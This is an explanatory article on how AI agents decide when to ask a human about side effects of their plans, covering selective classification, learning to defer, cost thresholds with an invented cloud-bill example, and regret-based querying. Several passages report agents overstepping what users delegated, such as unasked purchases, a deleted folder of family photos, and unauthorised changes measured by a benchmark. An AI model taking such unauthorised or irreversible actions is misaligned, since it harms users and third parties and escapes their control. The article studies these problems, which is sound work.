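# Learning When to Defer to Humans About the Side Effects of Proposed Plans

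## What is an agent deciding when it asks about a side effect?

An AI agent is a program that takes a goal from a user and pursues it by acting: it runs code, moves files, sends messages, spends money. Any plan that reaches the goal will also change things that are not part of the goal, and these further changes are the plan's side effects. Most of them bother nobody. A few would have drawn a firm no from the user, or from someone else, if either had seen them coming. An agent that plans on someone's behalf therefore needs a way to settle which side effects it may simply cause, which it should avoid, and which it should put to a human before it acts. To put one to a human is to defer, or ask, and the human who gets the question is the reviewer. (Much of the technical literature says "expert".)

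### Why nobody can write the list

An agent may need to ask about side effects because users are unlikely to be able to state in advance everything they would reject. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, where the quickest route goes through a vase of water. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalise breaking it, but the robot could also damage an electrical socket or the plaster on the walls. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every such disruption. If the objective covers only the box, everything else has a value of zero, so the robot may damage much of the room to deliver the box slightly faster.

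They added that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. The effects that matter are therefore the objectionable ones, which the user or another affected person would reject if they understood them. Other people's objections count because the person harmed is often not the user. Understanding matters because a user who clicks "OK" on a line of machine identifiers hasn't knowingly approved any particular effect.

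An agent usually doesn't know at first which side effects are negative. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) attributes this to the difficulty of identifying such effects beforehand, deployment in places unlike those where designers tested the system, and preferences that vary between people and cultures. In one example, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea mistook a sleeping woman's hair for dust and locked into it, a problem that surfaced only after the product had reached Asia.

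The list is even longer for software agents. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* that it may be impossible to define harm precisely in open-ended settings, and that generative models can find new solutions whose harms nobody had thought to rule out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) notes that economists recognize the same problem in contracts, where the parties cannot specify an outcome for every state of the world.

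If the user forbade all side effects, the agent could do nothing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, counts purchases, emails and deleted files as side effects, and even generating text, because it uses the user's time and money.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, reviewed 695 documented incidents and coded 261 in which a system went beyond what the user thought they had delegated. Many of these were small, such as an assistant that bought a dozen eggs when a journalist had only asked it to find cheap ones. In one of the more serious cases, a user asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to clean up a desktop, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. Incident databases only include reported cases, so we can infer little from the count about how often this happens.

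*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents make unauthorised changes, using tasks that each contain a trap. Its benchmark has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and a program compares every change the agent makes with the changes the user authorised. Eleven models from early 2026 made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Much of this comes from deliberately ambiguous requests. When the request was unambiguous, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. Unauthorised changes are not always objectionable, since nobody may mind an extra comment on a ticket, and a change the user authorised can still hurt a third person.

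### An invented example: the cloud bill

A hypothetical company tells an agent to cut its cloud bill, and the agent plans to shut down machines that look idle. One of them may produce a colleague's nightly report, which the person who gave the order has never heard of.

The agent makes 1,000 plans a week, and 40 of them (4%) contain an objectionable side effect. A review costs 1 unit for the reviewer's time. Carrying out an objectionable effect costs 50 units. A detour, which is a costlier plan that reaches the goal without the side effect in question, costs 5 units. Here, the agent might leave the doubtful machine running and find the saving elsewhere.

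For any one plan, the agent has these options:

- Proceed. This costs nothing if nobody would object, and 50 if somebody would.
- Take the detour. This costs 5 either way, and the agent never finds out whether it was necessary.
- Ask. This costs 1, plus another 5 if the reviewer objects and the agent then has to take the detour.

None of these works well as a blanket policy. Always proceeding loses 40 × 50 = 2,000 units a week, and always taking the detour loses 5,000. Asking about every plan loses 1,200, with 1,000 for the reviews and 200 for the 40 detours, even if the reviewer never makes a mistake. An agent that already knew which 40 plans were bad would lose only the 200. The other 1,000 comes from not knowing, and a good rule for when to ask, which these same losses determine, can save part of it.

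People often don't want an agent to take a detour around a side effect, even when the detour looks like the safe choice. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. If going around the rug takes ten times as long, the owner may well prefer some dirt. In other cases the detour adds little time or effort. When a user wants old promotional emails deleted, OpenAI would have the assistant offer to archive them instead, so that the user can get them back.

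The least realistic number in the example is the fixed burden of 1 unit per review. Bansal and colleagues describe an agent that runs a user's social media accounts and reports every draft and schedule change. The overwhelmed user misses the one notice that mattered, and a post goes out during a sensitive industry event. OpenAI gives a similar reason for not seeking confirmation of trivial actions: people get used to approving everything. So the hundredth question of the day probably burdens the user more than the first and helps less.

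### The two predictions

To choose among its options, the agent has to predict what the plan will change and whether anyone would object. For the cloud bill, it has to predict whether this machine produces the report and whether the colleague would mind losing it.

Suppose the agent puts 30% on the first and, if the machine does produce the report, 80% on the second. Then the objection probability, q, for losing that machine is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, leaving aside any other reason someone might miss it. An agent that is certain about the report but thinks the colleague has probably stopped reading it could also arrive at 0.24.

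Those two situations call for different next steps, so it helps to keep the predictions separate. An agent that is unsure what the machine does can read its job schedule without asking the reviewer. But inspecting the machine is unlikely to settle whether the colleague cares. Saisubramanian and colleagues make the same distinction for robots, since a robot may observe the scratch it has left on a wall without knowing that a scratch is undesirable.

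### What happens after the agent declines

Selective classification, learning to defer and abstention all concern models that sometimes decline to decide. The important difference between them is what happens next.

In selective classification, a classifier produces answers and a gate releases or withholds each one. Researchers judge the system on the answers it releases, and nothing further happens to the cases it withholds. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) notes that this framework limits how often the model may decline and assumes no expert is available afterward. Rejection learning, a closely related framework, sets a fixed penalty c for every case the model declines, so the model should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. Neither framework specifies who handles the declined cases.

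When a model declines to decide a case, a person usually has to decide it instead. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) therefore proposed learning to defer, which trains the model to improve the performance of the whole system, model and human together. In the paper's example, a program that looks for melanoma is bad at recognising the non-pigmented kind. Rejection learning would have it hand those cases over to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the program should decide them itself, despite its uncertainty. It should also hand over more of the cases that the doctor handles well, including some about which it is fairly confident.

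Madras and colleagues also showed when the two approaches are equivalent. Rejection learning applies the same penalty to every case the model passes on. Learning to defer applies the human's loss on that particular case, plus an optional fixed penalty. If the human's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for someone who never errs, the total penalty is constant and the two objectives are identical. Learning to defer therefore helps only when reviewers are better at some cases than at others. That seems likely for the cloud bill, since an engineer may know the machines very well but not know which reports the finance department reads.

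Abstention is the loosest of the three terms. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, defines it as refusing to answer a query, and includes half-refusals in which the model says it can't answer and then offers a guess. The definition leaves open whether anyone else takes over. *AgentAbstain* (2026) extends this research to agents that use tools, which abstain by holding back an action. This has its own drawback. If the agent leaves the doubtful machine running without telling anyone, the colleague keeps the report, but the company keeps paying for a machine that perhaps nobody needs.

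Asking about a side effect is closest to learning to defer. The difference is that in the set-up of Madras and colleagues the human takes over the case, whereas a planning agent gets an answer and then continues with either its plan or the detour.

### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

The usual measures come from selective classification. Coverage is the share of cases that the agent handles without asking. Selective risk is the error rate, or the average harm, among those cases. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a system's overall performance with a curve of risk against coverage, since declining more cases reduces coverage but can lower risk.

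Suppose the cloud agent asks about 200 of its 1,000 plans, including 30 of the 40 objectionable ones. Coverage is 80%. Of the 800 plans it carries out unasked, 10 are objectionable, so the selective risk is 1.25% as an error rate, or 500 / 800 = 0.625 units of harm per plan. Selective risk can mislead because it is averaged over only the plans carried out unasked. If the agent asks about 400 more harmless plans, selective risk doubles to 2.5% even though no more machines go down.

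*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to trade off risk and coverage. A company can cap the risk and have the agent ask as seldom as possible, or it can fix the coverage and minimise the risk. A company with one overworked reviewer has to take the second option, because the reviewer can answer only so many questions.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the side effects to which a calibrated agent gives q = 10%, about one in ten is objectionable. If 4% of the 1,000 plans are objectionable, an agent that gives each of them a probability of 4% is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which ones to ask about. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) combines calibration with selective classification and plots calibration against coverage to show how far one can trust the probabilities on the cases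 the model keeps.

### Concern and approval

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that an agent could learn to make the second prediction, the one about objections, from records of what people have done and what others thought of it. News, history, fiction, advice columns, court records and moral philosophy contain many examples of both. He also suggested contests in which members of the public try to "fool the AI" with hard cases. The result would be a broad model that predicts human approval and disapproval well enough to supply default constraints on an agent's plans and their side effects.

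Drexler distinguished this from predicting events. A model of approval can evaluate consequences that someone has already foreseen, including those of a perverse plan, but it may not help with consequences that nobody foresaw. The two predictions above differ in the same way.

He expected such models to be imperfect and briefly suggested a remedy. An imperfect model of what people approve of should contain a more reliable model of what concerns them. The system could then seek human advice when it expects concern and is unsure about approval, without seeking it too often.

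Both conditions are necessary. If the agent asked whenever it was uncertain about approval, it would ask too many questions. The cloud agent may not know whether the user prefers labels in capitals or lower case, but nobody cares. The agent also doesn't need to ask when people care about a side effect but it is confident of their answer. People care a great deal about the only backup of the customer database, and the agent can be confident enough of the answer to leave it alone. They may also care about a machine whose owner asked last week for its removal, and the agent can remove it without asking. The machine that may produce the nightly report meets both conditions, so the agent asks the reviewer about it.

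Drexler offers no experiment and little argument for the claim that concern is easier to predict than approval, but the claim is plausible. When people argue over whether something was acceptable, their disagreement shows that it matters to them but doesn't settle whether it was acceptable. Approval also depends on local facts much more than concern does. For example, a model trained on any large body of text will learn that people mind losing reports they rely on, but not whether a particular colleague still reads a particular report.

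Concern roughly tracks how bad the harm would be, and uncertainty about approval means q is well away from both 0 and 1. The invented example above assigns the same harm, 50, to every objectionable effect, so concern becomes a yes or no. Real harms vary widely in severity, and an agent that ranked its questions by q alone would rank the label above the database whenever it was less sure about the label.

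The proposal has weaknesses. "Approval" is ambiguous when the user and the colleague disagree, and Drexler thought the criteria might be fairly simple for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. A model of concern can also be wrong, and if it underestimates concern, the agent doesn't ask and no reviewer can catch the error. The model also doesn't help with effects the agent fails to predict. If the agent doesn't connect the machine to a report, it sees no cause for concern and switches the machine off without asking.

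## When is asking worth the reviewer's time?

An agent should ask when it expects the question to save more than it costs. The costs in the cloud example determine that threshold if we assume that the objection probability q is calibrated and the reviewer always answers correctly. Neither assumption holds for real agents and reviewers, but they make the rule easier to see.

### Chow's rule

The oldest version of the rule comes from character recognition, where Chow worked on it in 1957 and again in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). As in rejection learning, the machine receives a fixed penalty for declining to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general form, in which the machine finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and declines if that loss is larger than the penalty.

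DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply this to agents built on language models. Their agent makes a prediction that is right with probability p. Acting on it costs nothing if it is right and c_w if it is wrong, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × c_w. Handing the decision to a human always costs c_ℓ, the human's labour. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

p < 1 − c_ℓ / c_w.

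Their Theorem 1 states that, for a calibrated agent, this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost.

When the cloud agent proceeds, it is in effect predicting that nobody will object, and it is right with probability 1 − q. The penalty is 1 for a review and 50 for an error, such as a lost report, so the agent should ask when q is above 0.02. Even an agent that is 97% sure nobody would object should ask.

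### Adding the detour

This calculation assumes that the agent can drop the side effect for free once the reviewer objects. In the cloud example it has to take a detour costing 5, and it could also have taken that detour without asking anyone. The expected costs are then:

- Proceed: 50q
- Take the detour: 5
- Ask: 1 + 5q

Asking has a lower expected loss than proceeding when 1 + 5q < 50q, which means q > 1/45, or about 0.022. It has a lower expected loss than the detour when 1 + 5q < 5, which means q < 0.80. So the agent should proceed when q is below 0.022, ask when q is between 0.022 and 0.80, and take the detour when q is above 0.80.

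The lower limit is slightly higher than before because the company still pays for the detour after an objection, so an objection now saves 45 units instead of 50. There is now also an upper limit, because when the agent would otherwise take the detour, asking only helps if the reviewer says yes. At q = 0.9, there is a 10% chance of a yes, which would save 5 units, so asking saves 0.5 units on average but costs 1. The agent should therefore leave the machine running without asking.

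For the machine that may produce the nightly report, q was 0.24. The average loss would be 12 from proceeding, 5 from the detour, and 2.2 from asking. Asking reduces the loss most at q = 0.1, where the average loss is 1.5 from asking and 5 from either alternative.

Chow's rule has a similar middle band when there are two possible answers. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example where the penalty for declining to answer is a fifth of the penalty for an error, so the classifier declines when the probability of the positive class is between 0.2 and 0.8. That band is symmetrical because both errors are equally bad. The cloud agent's band extends much further down because it loses 45 units by wrongly proceeding and only 5 by wrongly taking the detour. The same paper notes that the classifier doesn't need an exact probability, only which side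 of each limit the probability is on. Likewise, the cloud agent makes the same choice whether q is 0.85 or 0.99.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derives two thresholds of this kind for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar. Doctors have used the idea for longer. Under Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model, a doctor should test only when the probability of disease lies between two limits. Below the lower limit the doctor does nothing, and above the upper limit the doctor treats without testing. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) applies this model to tuberculosis.

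How much the rule saves depends on how well the agent can tell plans apart. If it gives all 1,000 weekly plans the same q of 4%, it asks about every one and loses 1,200 units, as before. Suppose instead that it can sort them into 900 plans with q = 0.01 and 100 with q = 0.31, for the same total of 40 objectionable plans. It proceeds with the 900 and loses 450 units on the nine that turn out badly. It asks about the other 100 and loses 255, for a total of 705. The agent doesn't ask about the nine because catching them would take 900 more reviews.

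### How the limits move

If h is the harm, d the cost of the detour and r the cost of a review, asking is the cheapest option when

r / (h − d) < q < 1 − r / d.

| Situation | Harm | Detour | Review | Ask when q is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud example | 50 | 5 | 1 | 0.022 and 0.80 |
| Ten times the harm | 500 | 5 | 1 | 0.002 and 0.80 |
| Harm that is mostly reversible | 8 | 5 | 1 | 0.33 and 0.80 |
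| Busier reviewer | 50 | 5 | 3 | 0.067 and 0.40 |
| Costlier detour | 50 | 20 | 1 | 0.033 and 0.95 |
| Very cheap detour | 50 | 1 | 1 | never |

More severe harm lowers the lower limit but leaves the upper one unchanged. Severity doesn't affect the choice between asking and taking the detour, because both prevent the harm if the reviewer never errs. Medical tests do err, so severity moves both limits there. De Rooij and colleagues report thresholds for patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, based on doctors' decisions in hypothetical cases. The doctor should treat a stable hospital patient without testing only if the probability of disease is above 97%. For an unstable patient, the threshold is 23%, because a false negative could be fatal. An agent with a fallible reviewer would have a similar reason to take the detour without asking when the possible harm is severe.

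If someone can undo an effect, the harm h is whatever is lost in noticing and repairing it. *When Should Users Check?* (Weitekamp et al., 2025) offers a way to estimate this by adding up the time a user needs to confirm a step, diagnose an error, correct it and redo the work. In a study with 48 participants, tasks took 13.54% less time when a model based on these times determined where the agent stopped for confirmation than when users could only check at the end. In the cloud example, asking is never the best option if h is below 6.25. But h can be large even when the repair is easy, because people may notice the problem late. Anyone can restart a machine in a minute, but if nobody misses the report for a month, the company has lost a month of reports.

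The agent can also act first and show the reviewer the result afterward, which *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists as a common alternative to approval in advance. If checking the result takes the reviewer as long as answering a question, acting first is the better choice only if undoing the effect takes less effort than the detour.

The review cost r is the hardest of the three to treat as a constant. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one person, with separate costs for interrupting the person, the time taken to answer, and the tasks left waiting. They prove that no policy that scores each task on its own is optimal, because every question delays the others. An agent with other work can benefit from asking early, since it can continue that work while it waits. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that estimated how pairs of tasks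 delay each other cut total costs by 18–31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

Their agents can also search existing records for the answer, but each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 25% chance of success. After one failure, the next has a 17% chance, and after two failures, 10%. Eventually, asking the reviewer is more worthwhile than searching again.

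### What if nobody can state the costs?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that they assume fixed, known costs. More basically, Franc and colleagues note that errors and refusals may not even be measurable in the same unit. The cloud company would have to compare a reviewer's minutes with the loss of a colleague's report or, under another of the agent's plans, the possible exposure of a customer's home address.

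Harm to third parties adds a conflict of interest, because the company pays for the reviews and someone else bears the harm. If the company sets the harm at 6 units when the colleague would say 50, the agent never asks, and it will switch off a machine even when there is an 80% chance the colleague would object.

The rule works with rough numbers. In the week with 900 safe-looking plans and 100 doubtful ones, any harm estimate between about 9 and 105 units leads to the same decisions, so a company unsure whether the harm is 30 or 80 units can use either figure. This range is narrower when the agent's probabilities are spread evenly, because more plans then lie close to a limit.

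Setting thresholds without putting a value on each outcome doesn't avoid the comparison either. LookOut let users set its two thresholds directly, and Horvitz observed that such thresholds imply a set of underlying values. But people may not agree with the values their thresholds imply. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study in which 242 health professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh said they would treat tuberculosis above a probability of about 25%. Calculations from the professionals' own estimates of the relevant factors put the threshold at 2–3%. One explanation is that the formula leaves out something that matters to clinicians, who may consider a death from unnecessary treatment worse than a death from untreated disease. Another is that their intuition is wrong, and the gap alone doesn't show which is right. Someone who sets an agent's thresholds by feel could have a similar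 gap, for either reason.

#### Limits in place of prices

A company that doesn't want to assign relative costs to reviews and harms can cap selective risk or fix coverage instead. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) fixes coverage with "interruption budgets" that limit the number of questions. Franc and colleagues proved that both kinds of limit lead to the same strategy as Chow's costs, which is to ask when the expected loss is above a threshold and, if necessary, to choose at random among cases exactly at the threshold.

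A limit on questions therefore implies a penalty for each one. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) uses this in an algorithm that meets a cap on refusals by searching for the corresponding penalty per refusal. If a cap leaves the cloud agent asking only above q = 0.1, the company is acting as though an objectionable effect were worse than a detour by only ten times the burden of a review. The cap also stays the same in a week when the agent has twice as many dangerous plans.

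A cap on average harm can let the agent carry out risky plans without asking because its other plans are safe. Suppose the company allows objectionable effects in 2% of the plans that the agent carries out without asking. The 900 safe-looking plans have a rate of only 1%, so an agent that asks as seldom as the cap permits will also carry out 31 of the doubtful plans without asking, each with a 31% chance of an objection. The low average doesn't help a colleague who loses a report to one of these plans. The company also still has to put different harms on one scale to average them, unless it sets a separate limit for each kind.

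Saisubramanian and colleagues describe another approach that ranks the objectives. The agent puts its task first, then reduces side effects as far as it can without giving up more than a set amount of performance, called the slack. The cloud agent might give up as much as 10% of the savings to avoid disturbing anyone. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) notes the general trade-off that ranking avoids weights that are largely arbitrary but requires the user to choose a tolerance. The tolerance is a serious weakness for side effects, because the same 10% applies whether the harm is a late report or a deleted database.

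### Actions that always need approval

Many agents use fixed categories of action to decide when to ask. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company trained its agent to seek confirmation before actions that affect the outside world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. The agent did so in 91% of relevant cases, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and in at least 99.9% of tests involving payments, document permissions and high-stakes messages. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), developers label each type of action by whether it is always, never or possibly irreversible. The user must approve actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, while those that never are, such as scrolling, go ahead without approval. For actions that may be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model judges each case.

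"Always ask before irreversible actions" is a reasonable rule, but compared with the cost rule, it requires some unnecessary questions and misses some necessary ones. Suppose the cloud agent wants to permanently delete a temporary file it created, with q = 0.001 and a harm of 50 if someone needed the file. Proceeding costs 0.05 on average and asking costs about 1, yet the agent would have to ask because the deletion is irreversible. Now suppose it wants to stop a machine that anyone can restart, but doing so will probably make a report miss its deadline, with q = 0.5 and a harm of 20. Proceeding costs 10 on average and asking costs 3.5, yet the agent could proceed without asking because stopping the machine is reversible, even though missing the deadline is not.

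Finer categories would fix some of these mistakes. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by potential damage as well as reversibility, but warns that a very detailed classification is hard to maintain. Its scheme also has rules that forbid certain actions before any question reaches a human. These rules partly serve the same purpose as the upper limit, which a rule that can only require asking can't do.

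The best argument for fixed categories concerns very large harms. If wiping a production database counts as 50,000 units of harm, the agent should ask under the cost rule whenever q is above 0.00002. At that probability, an agent making 1,000 such plans a week would meet about one objection a year. Nobody could check whether its probabilities were accurate to that level, and an agent that wrongly rounded q down to zero would go ahead without asking. In practice, then, following the cost rule means always asking. A fixed category also needs no estimate of q, so it still works when the agent's probabilities are wrong, provided the agent recognises the category.

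The cost rule is more useful for routine actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, rejected 3% of its requests to take individual actions but 39% of the plans it presented for approval. If those rates were the true probabilities of an objection and the cloud example's costs applied, asking about an individual action would save only 0.35 units compared with proceeding, and asking about a plan would save about 2 units compared with taking the detour. The 3% is probably too low, because many users seem to click "approve" by reflex.

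Anthropic has since replaced most of these requests with an automated classifier. The classifier lets safe actions go ahead, and when it blocks a risky one, Claude usually finds a safer route or asks the user. Claude has the same three options as before, but it may try a detour before it asks. Under the decision rule, that order makes sense only if the detour takes little extra effort or an objection is very likely. Anthropic also sets fixed rules for some categories of action. The classifier should never approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

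## Which side effects should a planner ask about?

The cost rule applies to a side effect already in the agent's plan. But an agent usually has several ways to reach its goal, each with its own side effects, and the answer to one question can make another pointless. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) works out which side effects the agent should ask about in this case.

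The paper describes the world as a list of features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. The agent knows exactly how its actions change them. (Formally, it has the complete model of a factored Markov decision process, a standard way to describe step-by-step decisions.) It is unsure only about what the user will accept, so it sorts the features into three groups:

- Free: the agent knows it may change these, such as its own location.
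- Locked: the agent knows it must not change these.
- Unknown: the user hasn't said.

The agent treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise. A safely optimal plan is the best plan that changes only free features. The agent finds it with a linear program that maximises reward and rules out every state in which a locked or unknown feature has changed.

This default is much stricter than the cost rule because the agent never causes an unknown side effect, however small q is. The agent therefore needs no probabilities, and it causes nothing the user objects to as long as its model and the user's answers are correct. But it takes more detours or asks more questions, so Zhang and colleagues looked for the few unknown features that matter.

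### The carpet, the boxes and the doors

In their main example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. Nearby are a carpet, three boxes (b1, b2 and b3) and three doors (d1, which is open, and d2 and d3, which are closed). The boxes may contain fragile things, and only the user knows what is in them. The robot has four main routes, from fastest to slowest:

1. Cross the carpet and dirty it.
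2. Go through d1, move b1 and open d2.
3. Go through d1, move b2 and open d2.
4. Go through d1, walk around all the boxes and open d2.

A plan is a dominating policy if it is best under some combination of the user's answers. A feature is relevant if a dominating policy changes it. With seven unknown features there are 128 possible combinations of answers, but the algorithm doesn't need to plan for all of them. It first plans as if nothing were locked. The best plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. The algorithm then locks the carpet and plans again, which shows that b1 and d2 are also relevant. It continues until it finds no new relevant features.

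| Features locked | Best remaining route | Unknown features it changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cross the carpet | Carpet |
| Carpet | Move b1 | b1, d2 |
| Carpet, b1 | Move b2 | b2, d2 |
| Carpet, d2 | None of the four | – |
| Carpet, b1, b2 | Walk around the boxes | d2 |

Box b3 and door d3 never appear, because no best plan changes them under any combination of answers. Asking about either couldn't change what the robot does, even if b3 held something fragile.

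The four relevant features give 16 possible sets to lock, and the algorithm skips 11 of them. It can skip a set whenever a plan it has already found must still be the best. Seven of the skipped sets lock only boxes or doors, which doesn't affect the carpet route. Another locks the carpet and b2, which leaves the route that moves b1. The algorithm also skips the three sets that lock the carpet, d2 and at least one box, because locking the carpet and d2 already leaves the robot no route.

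Zhang and colleagues proved that this search finds every dominating policy. In the worst case the work still doubles with each additional relevant feature, but there may be far fewer relevant features than unknown ones. Similarly, in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009), an agent asking about rewards never asked about most combinations of state and action, but asked up to eight questions about a few that mattered a lot.

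### Choosing a limited number of questions

Some relevant features matter only in combination. The user's answer about b1 is useful only if the robot may also open d2. Suppose the robot asks about the carpet and d2, and the user permits only d2. The robot can then walk around the boxes, but that is the slowest of the four routes. Whether it should have asked about a box instead depends on how much time each answer could save.

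Zhang and colleagues consider an agent that may interrupt the user once, with a query about k features. Let Q be the features it asks about, C the features that are actually free, and V(F) the value of the best plan that changes no unknown features outside F. After the user answers, the agent may change only the features in both Q and C, so it obtains V(Q ∩ C). Had it asked about another set Q′, it would have obtained V(Q′ ∩ C). The difference is its regret, and the maximum regret of Q is

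MR(Q) = max over Q′ and C of [V(Q′ ∩ C) − V(Q ∩ C)].

The minimax-regret query is the set of k features with the smallest MR(Q), so the agent asks the questions that, in the worst case, fall least short of the best ones it could have asked.

The slides for Zhang and colleagues' talk include an example with three carpets and k = 2. The robot's cost is 0 if it crosses c1 and then c2, 1 if it crosses c1 and goes around c2, 10 if it crosses c3, and 20 if it avoids all three carpets.

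| The robot asks about | Worst case | Cost it pays | Cost with better questions | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 and c2 | Only c3 is free | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| c1 and c3 | Only c1 and c2 are free | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c2 and c3 | Only c1 and c2 are free | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The robot should ask about c1 and c3. Permission to cross c2 saves only 1, while permission to cross c3 saves 10 if c1 turns out to be locked. A greedy method that starts with the fastest route would ask about c1 and c2 instead, because that route crosses both.

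Minimax regret ignores how likely each answer is, so it can lead to questions that save less on average. Suppose c1 and c2 each have a 90% chance of being free and c3 has a 50% chance. Asking about c2 as well as c1 then saves 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81 on average, while asking about c3 instead saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5. An agent with good probability estimates should therefore ask about c2, as the greedy method does. If all three chances are 50%, asking about c3 saves more on average (2.5, compared with 0.25 for c2).

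Checking every set of k features would take too long in larger problems, so the algorithm starts with one set, finds the plan that would cause the most regret, and adds that plan's features to a pool. It skips sets that it can prove are no better than one it has already evaluated, and stops when it has considered every set of k features from the pool.

In the experiments, a robot crossed a 6×6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets, over 1,500 trials. Carpeted squares carried no penalty and the others carried a random penalty of up to 1, so the robot generally preferred carpet. A path along two edges had no carpet, so there was always a safe route. The algorithm always found a minimax-regret query, as proved, and was much faster than an exhaustive search, for which the paper only gives times up to k = 3. The greedy method often did as well when k was small. It fell furthest behind when the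 robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. When k was close to the number of unknown features, even random questions worked well.

These comparisons use worst-case regret, which the algorithm is designed to minimise. Zhang and colleagues also measured average regret when each carpet had a given probability of being free. Their algorithm still outperformed the greedy method unless that probability was close to 0 or 1.

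They also considered answers other than "free" and "locked". For instance, a user may let the robot open d2 if it closes the door afterward. When limited to two questions, the greedy method asks whether the robot may open d2 and whether it may leave it open. The minimax-regret method asks about d2 and the carpet, since closing a door takes only one extra step.

### What if there is no safe plan yet?

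The 2018 method improves on a safe plan that the agent already has. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where every route to the goal changes something the robot doesn't know it may change. The robot could stay still, but then it would never turn off the switch. It therefore asks about one feature at a time until it either has a safe plan or can tell the user that none exists. In a modified version of the switch example, permission to dirty the carpet gives the robot a safe plan, while learning that both the carpet and d2 are locked proves there is none.

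Here the robot does use estimates of how likely each feature is to be free, and it tries to minimise the expected number of questions. In the paper's small example, both routes to the switch cross carpet 1, then one crosses carpet 2 and the other crosses carpet 3. Carpet 1 has a 50% chance of being free, and carpets 2 and 3 each have a 60% chance.

The robot asks fewer questions on average if it starts with carpet 1 than if it starts with carpet 2 or 3. Half the time carpet 1 is locked, so no safe route exists and the robot can stop after one question. Otherwise it asks about carpet 2 and, if that is locked, carpet 3. The average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7 questions. An obvious alternative is to pick the route most likely to be safe and first ask about whichever of its carpets is most likely to be free. The robot then starts with carpet 2 or 3 and asks 2.24 questions on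 average.

Finding the best sequence is intractable in large problems, so the paper scores each possible question by how much progress it is likely to make toward either conclusion. To prove that no safe plan exists, the robot must find a locked feature in every candidate plan. To prove that one exists, it must find a free feature in every group of features that could block all the plans. In the example, those groups are carpet 1 alone, and carpets 2 and 3 together. Learning that carpet 1 is free covers one of the two groups, and learning that it is locked rules out both plans. Its score is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, compared with 0.5 for each of the others.

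This score came close to the optimal number of questions in 200 random trials at each of several grid settings. A second score, which takes more computation and also estimates whether a safe plan exists at all, performed slightly better. Computing the optimal question took about 41 seconds with 14 carpets, far longer than either score needed. Because the aim is only to ask few questions, the robot stops at any safe plan, even a very slow one. If the user will answer more questions, the robot can then use the 2018 method to look for a faster plan.

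### Choosing the form of the question

People can do more than say yes or no. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, let a robot choose both where to ask and what kind of feedback to request. It might ask a person to approve an action, rate how bad it is, choose the safer of two actions, demonstrate a safe one, or watch the robot and correct it. The robot groups similar situations and asks more often about groups where earlier feedback showed that it was wrong. It then selects the form of feedback with the highest score:

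ψ / (V × C) + √(log t / n).

Here ψ is the chance that the person will respond in that form, C is the effort it takes, and V is the remaining mismatch between the feedback so far and what the robot has learned from it. The robot has received that form n times by round t. The last term favours forms with a small n, so that the robot doesn't settle on one too early.

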